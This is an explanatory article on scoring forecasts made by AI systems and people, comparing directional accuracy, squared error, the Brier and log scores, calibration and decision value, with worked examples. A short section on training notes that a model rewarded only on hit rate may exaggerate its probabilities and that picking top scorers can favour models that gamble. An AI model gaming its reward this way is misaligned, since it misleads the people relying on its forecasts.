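# Directional accuracy or calibrated magnitudes: how to score the predictions of AI systems

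## What a forecast states and how it can be scored

Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call verification, compares forecasts with what later happened. It now matters in practice for AI systems because they estimate inflation before governments publish it, put odds on elections and sports results, and predict the weather, and people act on these forecasts. An evaluator has to summarize a record of forecasts and outcomes in a number, for example by counting how often the forecaster got the direction right or by measuring how far the stated numbers and probabilities were from the outcomes. These two methods can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, and neither measures how much the forecasts helped anyone.

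In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the start of the monsoon rains to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines two AI weather models with a statistical model of more than a century of rain-gauge records. The timing matters because a crop sown in an early burst of rain can fail in the dry spell that follows. That year the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, a pause the system predicted. In *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth reports that Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops because the message gave him confidence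 that the season would be long enough. He is one satisfied recipient, and the institute that quotes him helped build the forecast, but his case shows that scoring matters because a forecast can change what a farmer plants.

### Directions, quantities and probabilities

A message to Tiwari could have given a direction ("The rains will reach you later than usual"), a quantity ("The rains will start on 24 June") or a probability ("There is a 30% chance that the rains start next week"). One product can mix these forms. The block-level monsoon forecast that the India Meteorological Department launched in May 2026 gives probabilities up to four weeks ahead and, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026), has an error margin of around four days.

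The direction carries the least information. A reader can work out from the date whether it is early or late, and from a probability for every week which week is most likely, but can't recover the date from the direction or the probabilities from the most likely week. Aitken and colleagues call this loss of information "coarsening" and advise against it. In their example, there is a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start. A farmer who depends on the crop for a living may find that too risky for planting, while a neighbour with a secure income outside agriculture may go ahead. The flat message that the true onset is not expected within two weeks omits the probability both farmers need.

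An economic forecast can be treated as a quantity, a direction or a bet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports AI models' hourly estimates of US economic statistics up to the official release. GPT-5's estimate of March 2026 consumer price inflation stayed around 2.7% until early April, then jumped to around 3% on 8 April, two days before the release. Comparing this quantity with the consensus, the median forecast of professional economists, gives a prediction of whether inflation will come in above or below the consensus. The researchers also turned the estimates into bets by placing a simulated dollar each hour on whichever range of values contained the latest estimate.

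### The scores, with a calculation for each

**Directional accuracy**, or the hit rate, is the share of forecasts that correctly predict the direction of a change or, for a yes-or-no question, give the higher probability to the answer that turns out to be correct. Suppose inflation was 2.7% last month, a forecaster predicts 3.0% for this month, and the published figure is 3.2%. This is a hit because the forecaster correctly predicted a rise, and forecasts of 2.8% or 9% would have counted equally. The *magnitude-weighted* hit rate weights each forecast by the size of the actual change, so a correct forecast counts four times as much for a four-point change as for a one-point change, but it still doesn't take into account the size of the change the forecaster predicted.

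**Squared error** is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual quantity. Here it is (3.0 − 3.2)² = 0.04. Squaring makes large misses dominate the average. One miss of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the total, as much as four misses of 0.2.

Evaluators scoring forecasts of a quantity also need to make clear what the forecast number should represent, or an ignorant forecaster can score better than an expert. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value was usually small but occasionally very large. A "statistician" who knew the process stated the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" said 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (the size of the miss), 0.96 against 0.97. This happened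 because the mean minimises expected squared error, whereas expected absolute error is minimised by the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge, but was told in advance that absolute error would be used and so stated the median, got 0.86. Gneiting concludes that evaluators must either disclose the score beforehand or say which summary they want.

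**The Brier score** is the squared error of a probability forecast, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what the score adds to the hit rate, using an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both forecasts favour "yes", so both have an expected hit rate of 60%. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while Bob's is 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

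A Brier score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knows only that an event happens 5% of the time, and predicts 5%, has an expected score of 0.0475. One who knows only that a coin is fair, and predicts 50%, scores 0.25, which is worse. Comparing forecasters therefore requires giving them the same questions, or scoring each against a baseline forecaster who answered the same questions.

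**The log score** is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Alice gets ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the event occurs and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it does not, for an average of −0.67. Bob gets 0 when he is right and minus infinity when he is wrong. Had he said 99%, he would have scored −4.6 on a miss and −1.85 on average. Unlike the Brier score, which limits the penalty for a confident error to 1, the log score has no limit. Both scores are *strictly proper*: a forecaster's expected score is best only when it reports the probability it believes.

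**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. Events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, evaluators sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and average the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance and five happen, the gap in that bin is 20 percentage points.

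A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom is elected, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her front-runners win 20% of the time instead of the stated 10%, and her ECE is about one percentage point. Part of that error comes from the tiny sample, since a bin of five cases cannot show a frequency of 10%. But her forecast was plainly the more useful of the two, and it has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster. Her forecast had *resolution*, meaning that its probabilities separated cases that turned out differently.

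Poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix. Aitken and colleagues found that the raw probabilities from one of their AI weather models were overconfident, and they corrected them with a standard statistical adjustment fitted to past seasons. The first conclave forecaster could not use such an adjustment to find out which cardinals were the front-runners.

**Value to a user** is how much better someone does on average with the forecast than without it. In the planting decision, suppose early planting earns a farmer 2 if the rains hold and loses her 10 if they fail, while waiting earns 0. The rains fail in 15% of seasons, so without a forecast she plants early and averages 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.2. A calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of failure in half of the seasons and 0% in the other half. At 30%, planting early would lose 1.6 on average, so she waits. At 0%, she plants early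 and earns 2. Her average rises to 1.0, so the forecast is worth 0.8 a season to her. Her neighbour has other income and would lose only 3 from a failed crop. Planting early is his best choice even at 30%, so the forecast never changes his decision and is worth nothing to him.

The forecast's Brier score is the same for both farmers. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the forecasting researcher Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." They gain it by influencing decisions. Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines quality as correspondence with what happened and value as the benefit to a decision maker. Murphy pointed to studies in which higher quality, judged by a single measure, did not always bring higher value.

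### Two examples in which the scores disagree

Four imaginary forecasters show how direction and squared error can conflict as measures of a forecast. Each forecaster predicts changes in a price, and a trader following that forecaster buys one unit when the forecast is positive, sells one when it is negative, and does nothing when it is zero. A and B face price changes of +1, +1 and −4. C and D face +1, −1, +1 and −1.

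| Forecaster | Forecasts | Hit rate | Mean squared error | Trading profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 2 of 3 | 6.92 | −2 |
| B | −0.5, −0.5, −3 | 1 of 3 | 1.83 | +2 |
| C | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 4 of 4 | 4 | +4 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

A has twice B's hit rate but loses money, because its two hits earn 1 each and its one miss costs 4. That miss also accounts for 20.25 of A's total squared error of 20.75. B misjudges both small moves but catches the large one, so squared error ranks B above A, as the trader would. The magnitude-weighted hit rate also puts B ahead, because B gets the direction right for 4 of the 6 points of movement and A for only 2.

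For C and D, squared error is the misleading score. C gets the direction of every move right but forecasts three times its size, so it is off by 2 every time. D always forecasts zero and is off by only 1, so it scores better. Yet a trader would pay for C's forecasts and has no use for D's. Anyone with a record of C's past forecasts could also divide the next one by three and have it exactly right, but rescaling can't improve D's forecasts because they are all zero.

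Trading one unit at a time is only one way to use a forecast. Someone placing equal stakes on "up" or "down" at even odds would have done better with A than with B. A wholesaler who orders stock to match the forecast change, and pays for every unit of mismatch, would prefer D to C. Neither directional accuracy nor squared error always ranks forecasts by how useful they are.

Actual AI models also rank differently on different scores, though the differences are less stark. Yang and colleagues tested models on prediction-market questions and singled out five. Among these, Claude Sonnet 4 was third on the Brier score and first on calibration, while Grok-4 was second on the Brier score and fourth on betting returns. The returns ranked second to fourth differed by less than their margins of error, but there was a clear gap between GPT-5, which came first with 94.3 cents back for each dollar staked,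 and Llama-4-Scout, which came last with 80.5 cents.

### Training on a score and reporting a score

A score can be used to evaluate forecasts a model has already made, which doesn't change the model, or to train it. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a *reward* for each answer the model produces, and training shifts the model towards the kinds of answers that received higher rewards.

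A flawed score causes different problems in evaluation and in training. If an evaluator publishes only the hit rate, readers can't see the difference between Alice and Bob, but Alice's 60% is still available to anyone who wants to use it. If a developer trains a model on the hit rate, the model may stop reporting 60% at all, because the reward is the same for 60% and 100%. An evaluator can also publish several scores and let readers weigh them, whereas training needs a single number, even if that number combines several scores.

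Developers who test many models and keep the top scorer are also optimising for the score, and Paleka and colleagues warn that this can favour models that gamble. Suppose the answers to ten questions all depend on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster who says 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who treats one result as certain gets either 0 or 1. Its average of 0.5 is worse, but half the time it gets a perfect score that nobody can beat. A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this, because it ensures that honest forecasts have the best expected score, not that they are the most likely to finish first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way.

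Training on past events raises a separate problem, because one question can reveal the answer to another. If a model learns from one question who won an election, it is no longer forecasting when a question later in training asks who will win the primaries before that election. An evaluator can avoid this by testing the model on both questions without updating it.

Which score developers should use as the reward when they train a forecasting model is a separate question from which scores people should report when they judge one. Theory can establish which forecast earns the best expected score under each rule. The track records of economists and live tests of AI systems on economic releases, share prices and world events indicate how often the scores conflict in practice. Training experiments bear most directly on the choice of reward, and experiments on people who receive forecasts test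 whether a better score leads to better decisions.

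## Which report each score rewards, in theory

A forecaster who wants a good score will state whatever earns it on average, which may not be what she believes. Let q be the probability she believes and p the probability she states. If S(p, y) is her reward for stating p when the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), her expected reward is

S(p; q) = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as *proper* if S(q; q) ≥ S(p; q) for every p and q, so that no report beats the honest one. The score is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that every other report does worse.

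The Brier score is a penalty, so here the forecaster wants the lowest expected value. That value is

B(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The derivative of B(p) with respect to p is −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected penalty is lowest only at p = q. B(p) can also be written as q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so reporting p instead of q raises the expected penalty by (p − q)². Bob, who said 100% about an event with a 60% chance, therefore had an expected penalty 0.4² = 0.16 higher than Alice, who said 60%. For the expected log score, the derivative is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = q.

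Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. If she believes an event is 60% likely and reports p, her expected score is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This rises with p, so she does best by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery reject the equivalent score for forecasts of quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal". They also warn that skill scores, which express a forecaster's average score as an improvement over a baseline such as the historical frequency, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. However, Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

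### The convex curve behind a proper score

Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no questions comes from a convex curve, meaning a curve that never dips below any of its tangent lines. If G(p) is the height of the curve at p and G′(p) its slope, the rewards are

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p).

Putting these into the formula for the expected reward gives G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). This is the height, at the forecaster's true belief q, of the line tangent to the curve at her report p. No tangent rises above the curve, and the tangent at q touches it there, so she can't do better than report q. If she reports something else, her expected loss is the gap at q between the curve and the tangent she picked.

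*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the general result for a finite number of outcomes, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) with an extension, and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with the complete version. The form above comes from Savage (1971).

The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a reward, comes from the smooth U-shaped curve G(p) = −p(1 − p). The hit rate comes from a V-shaped curve, where G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is the probability that a forecaster who believes p and names the likelier side is right. Each arm of the V is straight, so the tangents at 0.51 and 0.99 are the same line. A forecaster with a belief of 60% therefore expects a score of 0.6 from either report, and 0.4 from any report below 50%. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the hit rate is proper, but every other report on the same side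 of 50% ties with it, so the hit rate is not strictly proper.

The hit rate therefore doesn't penalize overstatement. A forecaster who believes 51% and reports 99% has the same expected hit rate as if she had reported 51%, whereas under the Brier score her expected penalty rises by 0.48² = 0.23, almost double the 0.25 she would expect from an honest report. The hit rate doesn't reward exaggeration either, so she may choose between 51% and 99% out of habit or a wish to sound sure.

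All strictly proper scores reward the same report most, but they penalize other reports differently because their curves bend differently. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is 2% is 0.0001, the same as for saying 50% when it is 51%. Under the log score, the penalty for the error at 1% is about twenty times as large as for the error at 50%. These differences can matter in training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models on five strictly proper scores and got five differently calibrated forecasters.

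### Means, medians and signs

As the simulated asset forecasts showed, squared error rewards reporting the mean, and absolute error rewards reporting the median. For squared error, let x be the forecast and μ the mean of the forecaster's probability distribution for the outcome. Her expected squared error is the variance of that distribution plus (x − μ)², which is smallest when x = μ.

Absolute error rewards reporting the median. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error if the outcome lies below the forecast and reduces it if the outcome lies above. This lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to lie above, so the gain stops at the median. The hit rate rewards any forecast with the same sign as the median, whatever its size. Any positive forecast is right whenever the outcome is positive, so the forecaster should state a positive number if a rise is more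 likely than a fall.

The targets can have opposite signs. Suppose a price has a 60% chance of rising by 1 and a 40% chance of falling by 3. Its median change is +1 and its mean change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The table gives the long-run result of making the same forecast every time.

| Forecast | Hit rate | Magnitude-weighted hit rate | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
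| +1 | 60% | 33% | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| −0.6 | 40% | 67% | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| −50 | 40% | 67% | 49.4 | 2,444 |

The best answer under the hit rate is "up", but anyone who buys on that advice loses an average of 0.6 each time. Under the magnitude-weighted hit rate, the best answer is "down", because falls account for 1.2 of the 1.8 points of movement expected per case. In general, saying "up" scores the average size of the rises and saying "down" scores the average size of the falls, with all other cases counted as zero in each average. The first average minus the second is the mean, so "up" is the better answer exactly when the mean is positive.

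Gneiting proved that multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast in the same way as multiplying the probabilities by that weight. In the example, weighting by size turns the 60% chance of a rise and the 40% chance of a fall into one third and two thirds, so a fall is more likely under the weighted probabilities.

But the magnitude-weighted hit rate weights each forecast only by the size of the actual move, so forecasts of −0.6 and −50 get the same score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that this score tests a forecast at only one of the thresholds that squared error covers. For a threshold θ, the penalty is |y − θ| if the forecast and the outcome y fall on opposite sides of θ, and zero otherwise. With θ at zero, this is the magnitude-weighted hit rate expressed as a penalty. The forecast affects its expected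 value only by putting the mean above or below zero. Adding up the penalties over all possible thresholds and doubling the total gives the squared error, whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the mean.

The forecast of 3.0% inflation, when the published figure was 3.2%, is penalized only at thresholds between the two, where the penalty |y − θ| averages 0.1. Over a width of 0.2 that comes to 0.02, and doubling it gives the squared error of 0.04. A forecast of 9% would be penalized at every threshold from 3.2% to 9%, for a squared error of 33.64. If the only threshold is last month's 2.7%, neither forecast is penalized. If the penalty is a fixed amount instead of |y − θ|, the threshold at zero gives the plain hit rate and the sum over all thresholds gives the absolute error. Ehm and colleagues liken the fixed penalty to a bet with a fixed stake and the varying one to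 an investment whose return grows with the outcome.

Other popular scores reward stranger reports. In Gneiting's simulated asset market, a forecaster who expects a mean value of 1 should state 1 under squared error and 0.455 under absolute error. If the absolute error is divided by the forecast, the forecaster should state 2.366. Dividing it by the actual value instead gives the absolute percentage error, under which the forecaster should state a number as close to zero as possible. In three surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error. For some quantities, no score makes an honest estimate the best report. Gneiting proves this for *conditional value-at-risk*, a popular measure of financial risk defined as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

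### Murphy's split of the Brier score

A strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy, but a forecaster can be honest and know very little. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy separated the two matters by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability. Suppose that n of the N forecasts in a record state the probability p, that the event follows in a fraction f of those cases, and that it happens in a fraction b of all cases (the *base rate*). Then

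Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each group counts in proportion to n/N. The first term measures miscalibration, and zero is best. Meteorologists call it reliability, confusingly, since a high value is bad. The second term is resolution, which lowers the score and so improves it. The last is uncertainty, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

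In the earlier planting example, the rains fail in 30% of seasons in the risky half and never in the safe half, or 15% of seasons overall. The table breaks down the scores of three forecasts for these seasons.

| Stated chance of failure | Hit rate | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% every season | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| 30% or 0% | 85% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.105 |
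| 60% or 0% | 65% | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.15 |

A forecast that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which cases are riskier than others. Its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, which *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* describes as the score of a "base rate judge". This forecast and the one that sorts the seasons by risk get the same hit rate, because neither ever puts the chance of failure above 50%, but only the sorted forecast was useful to the farmer who could not afford a failed crop.

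The exaggerated forecast of 60% or 0% scores worse than the base rate. By the rule in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration, and this forecast's resolution does not. But it sorts the seasons as well as the forecast above it in the table, and reading every "60%" as 30% would make the two identical. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of correction to compute miscalibration and resolution. Miscalibration is how much the correction lowers the score (0.15 − 0.105 = 0.045), and resolution is how far the corrected score falls below the base rate's (0.1275 − 0.105 = 0.0225). Zhu and Ebert note that the correction cannot improve resolution.

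Resolution also doesn't depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible miscalibration. The forecaster's hit rate is zero, but anyone who reversed the forecasts would always be right. An evaluator who reports resolution without calibration would rank this forecaster equal to a perfect one.

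Estimating the terms takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30% in only ten cases, chance produces an expected squared gap of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021 between the stated probability and the observed frequency. That is about as large as the resolution term in the planting example. Evaluators also usually have to group forecasts into bins, and the results depend on which bins they choose. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, splits into the same three parts.

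### Calibrated quantities

A forecaster of quantities is calibrated if predicted sizes match actual sizes on average. In the months for which she predicts a rise of 0.3 points, for example, the rises should average 0.3. Economists usually check this by fitting a straight line,

outcome = a + b × forecast + error,

and testing whether the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. Forecaster C, who got every direction right but predicted moves three times too large, has an intercept of 0 and a slope of one third.

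Murphy's split also applies to squared error, with the variance of the outcomes as the uncertainty term. It shows that C lost to D, who always predicted zero, only because of miscalibration. C's squared error of 4 consists of 4 for miscalibration, minus 1 for resolution, plus 1 for uncertainty. D has no miscalibration and no resolution, so D's squared error is just the 1 for uncertainty.

Forecasts with a slope of 1 are typically smaller than the moves they predict. Suppose a price has a 60% chance of rising by 1 and a 40% chance of falling by 1. The mean is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a calibrated forecaster predicts +0.2, although the price never moves by 0.2. This is called *shrinkage*. The weaker the evidence, the closer a calibrated forecast of the mean lies to the average outcome. If calibrated forecasts account for 10% of the variance of the outcomes, their standard deviation is about 32%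 of the outcomes' (the square root of 0.1). An evaluator who compares the typical size of the forecasts with the typical size of the moves will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is too cautious. Absolute error doesn't reward shrinkage in this example, because it rewards reporting the median, which is +1.

Calibration is weak evidence of how much a forecaster knows, for quantities as well as for probabilities. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends the split between calibration and resolution to all consistent and proper scores. It criticises the usual econometric checks because they test only calibration and miss the information in the forecasts.

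Forecasters can also state a range. A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time. This property is called *coverage*, and it is easy to fake. A forecaster could make eight of every ten intervals wide enough to be sure of containing the outcome, and the other two too narrow to contain it. Gneiting and Raftery argue that forecasters should aim for the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated, and they propose an *interval score* that accounts for both width and calibration. For an 80% interval, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. For an interval from 2.8% to 3.4%, the penalty is 0.6 if inflation is 3.2% and 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.6 if it is 3.5%.

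A careless penalty for wide forecasts rewards forecasters for understating their uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery examine a criterion that adds the forecaster's stated variance to the squared error of her mean. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting zero variance, however uncertain she is.

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single number or interval by stating a probability for every possible value. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades such a forecast by treating each value z as a yes-or-no question, "Will the outcome be z or less?", and adding up the Brier scores:

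CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to inflation of 3.0% and 3.4%, and the figure is 3.2%. Between 3.0 and 3.4, F(z) is 0.5, so the squared difference between F(z) and 1{y ≤ z} is 0.25 throughout, and the total penalty is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. A forecaster who stated 3.0% with certainty would get a penalty of 0.2, the same as her absolute error, so evaluators can compare single numbers and full distributions on one scale.

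The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Unlike the log score, it gives credit for probability placed near the outcome but not exactly on it. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) applies the three-way split to the CRPS too, so an evaluator can distinguish a forecaster whose distributions are badly calibrated from one whose distributions are merely vague.

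### The case for scoring direction

One argument for the hit rate is that a single extreme outcome cannot dominate it. Suppose a forecaster misses by 0.2 nine times and by 2 once. The large miss makes up 92% of her total squared error but counts as only one of ten cases in her hit rate. If that miss comes from a typing error in the data, the hit rate is the better guide.

That is a reason to avoid squared error, but not to ignore size altogether. In absolute error, the large miss makes up 53% of the total. The *Huber loss* squares small misses and grows linearly for larger ones, and *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats squared and absolute error as the two extremes of the Huber family. But making a score robust to large misses moves its target away from the mean. In the skewed example, the 40% chance of −3 is a real risk, not a data error,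 and a score that underweights it favours the losing trade.

Although the hit rate is robust, it can need more forecasts than the correlation does to detect skill. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, centred on zero and have a correlation of 0.1, the expected hit rate is 53.2%. It takes nearly 1,000 independent forecasts to put that rate two standard errors above 50%, but only about 400 to put the correlation two standard errors above zero. The gap narrows and can reverse when extreme values are more frequent.

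Scoring only the big moves can reward bad forecasts if the evaluator selects those moves after seeing the outcomes. Suppose a price has a 90% chance of rising by 1 and a 10% chance of falling by 3. The mean and median are both positive, but if only moves larger than 2 count, the forecast that scores best is always "down". *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) discusses this "forecaster's dilemma", in which scoring only the catastrophes that happened rewards forecasters for predicting catastrophe every time.

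The hit rate is also easy to explain, but a number such as 60% is hard to interpret without a benchmark. If a series rises in 85% of months, "always up" scores 85%. According to *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts* (2024), evaluators usually compare a forecaster with random guesses or with the assumption that the last direction will persist. They can also use a score that gives every constant forecast the same expected value. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) calls such scores equitable and examines which forecasts they encourage. One example is the Peirce skill score, the share of rises correctly called minus the share of falls wrongly called rises. It gives "always up" a zero. However, because falls are rare, a correctly called fall counts for more than a correctly called rise, and the best policy is to say "up"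 only when the chance of a rise exceeds 85%. This makes the score hardly easier to explain than a Brier score, since a forecaster who believes that a rise has a 70% chance should say "down".

Even the direction of a forecast can be ambiguous when it combines several opinions. If two advisers predict +1 and a third predicts −3, the majority direction is up but the average is negative. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) found that agreement among AI advisers forecasting financial returns appeared to be a sign of reliability only when the direction was taken from their average. When the advisers largely agreed, they got the direction right 53.2% of the time. When they agreed less, the sign of their average was right only 44.1% of the time, but the majority direction was right 54.3% of the time.

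A better argument for direction is that some decisions depend on nothing else. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who says 90% when the true chance is 60% and the market price implies 50%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market, yet buying one contract at 50 cents earns an average of 10 cents. But how much to bet also depends on the size of the probability. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for choosing stakes, someone who believes 90% should bet 80% of their money at these odds. Doing so repeatedly would lose about a quarter of it per bet in the long run, despite always being on the right side. With the correct probability of 60%, the formula gives a stake of 20%, and the money grows by about 2% per bet.

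A score that combines direction and size can unintentionally reward forecasts that are closer to zero than the forecaster expects the outcome to be. The organisers of a contest to predict changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa used absolute error plus a penalty, which applied when the forecast and the outcome were on opposite sides of zero and both more than about 5% away from it. No submitted model beat a constant forecast of "no change". *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains why. The penalty grew with the size of the forecast, so forecasters could reduce their risk by staying close to zero. In the paper's example, a forecaster is 62% sure of a rise of more than about 5%, and expects a mean change of 0.167 and a median of 0.120 on a logarithmic scale. The forecast with the best expected score is only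 0.06, and even a forecast of zero has a better expected score than her mean.

To check this on the contest data, Bracher and colleagues built a simple model from recent death counts and adjusted its forecasts to suit the combined score. The adjusted forecasts had an average penalty of 0.363, lower than the 0.374 for predicting "no change". But their squared error was 0.662, compared with 0.575 when the model's means were used as the forecasts. The contest's scoring committee had already decided to rely mainly on squared error.

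Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring size and direction separately, using squared or absolute error for the quantity and the Brier score for the stated probability of a rise. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −3 can then report a mean of −0.6 and a 60% probability of a rise. These honest answers have the best expected scores under squared error and the Brier score, respectively.

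## What a forecast is worth to the person who acts on it

A forecast's value to a user, or *value of information*, depends on the best choice she could have made without it. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguishes value from quality and from consistency, meaning whether forecasters state what they believe. Proper scores deal with consistency and quality, but value also depends on what the user can do in response to the forecast and how much harm her mistakes would do.

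Granger and Pesaran, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation* (1996), proposed judging forecasts by the average value the decision maker actually gets from them. Meteorologists were already using decision theory this way, but textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it, as Granger and Pesaran pointed out in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000).

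### Protecting against a storm

The simplest case has two states of the world and two actions. A shopkeeper on the coast can put up storm shutters, which costs C whether or not a storm comes, or leave them down, which costs L if one does. If the chance of a storm is p, leaving them down costs pL on average. She should put them up when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than her *decision threshold*, C/L. Palmer and Richardson recommend the same rule for ensemble forecasts, in which meteorologists run a weather model many times and take the share of runs that produce the event as its probability.

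The rule covers any choice between two actions when only two things can happen. A false alarm wastes C, and a missed storm costs L − C more than protection would have, so the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. The farmer in the planting example would give up 2 by waiting needlessly and lose 10 by planting before the rains failed, so her threshold was 2/12, or 17%. Her neighbour's was 2/5, or 40%. The forecast of 30% fell between the two, so she waited and he planted.

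Suppose that, over 100 days, a forecaster honestly gives a 2% chance of a storm on 50 days, 20% on 40 days and 60% on 10 days. If she is calibrated, there will be 1, 8 and 6 storms on those groups of days, or 15 in all. Protection costs 10 and an unprotected storm costs 100, so protecting saves the shopkeeper money on average when the chance of a storm is above 10%. Without a forecast, the shopkeeper's best policy is to protect every day, which costs 1,000, since never protecting would cost 1,500.

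If the forecaster says only which outcome is likelier, the forecast is "storm" on the ten days at 60% and "no storm" on the other 90. A shopkeeper who follows it pays 100 for protection and loses 900 to the nine storms on the other days. Her total of 1,000 is what she would pay to protect every day, so the forecast is worth nothing to her. If she is given the probabilities, she protects on the 50 days at 20% or 60%, which costs 500, and loses 100 to the one storm on the remaining days. Her total is 600, so the probabilities are worth 400 to her.

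The cheaper policy scores worse on directional accuracy. Forecasts of "storm" on ten days and "no storm" on the other 90 are right on 87 days. If we count the shopkeeper's decision to protect as a forecast of a storm, she is right on only 63 days, because she puts up the shutters on 36 calm days.

The next table repeats the calculation for other costs of protection. The loss from an unprotected storm stays at 100, so each cost is also the user's threshold in per cent.

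| Cost of protection | Best policy without a forecast | Following the likelier side | Using the probabilities | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 950 | 350 | 75 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 150 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 850 | 225 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 750 |
| 70 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,050 |

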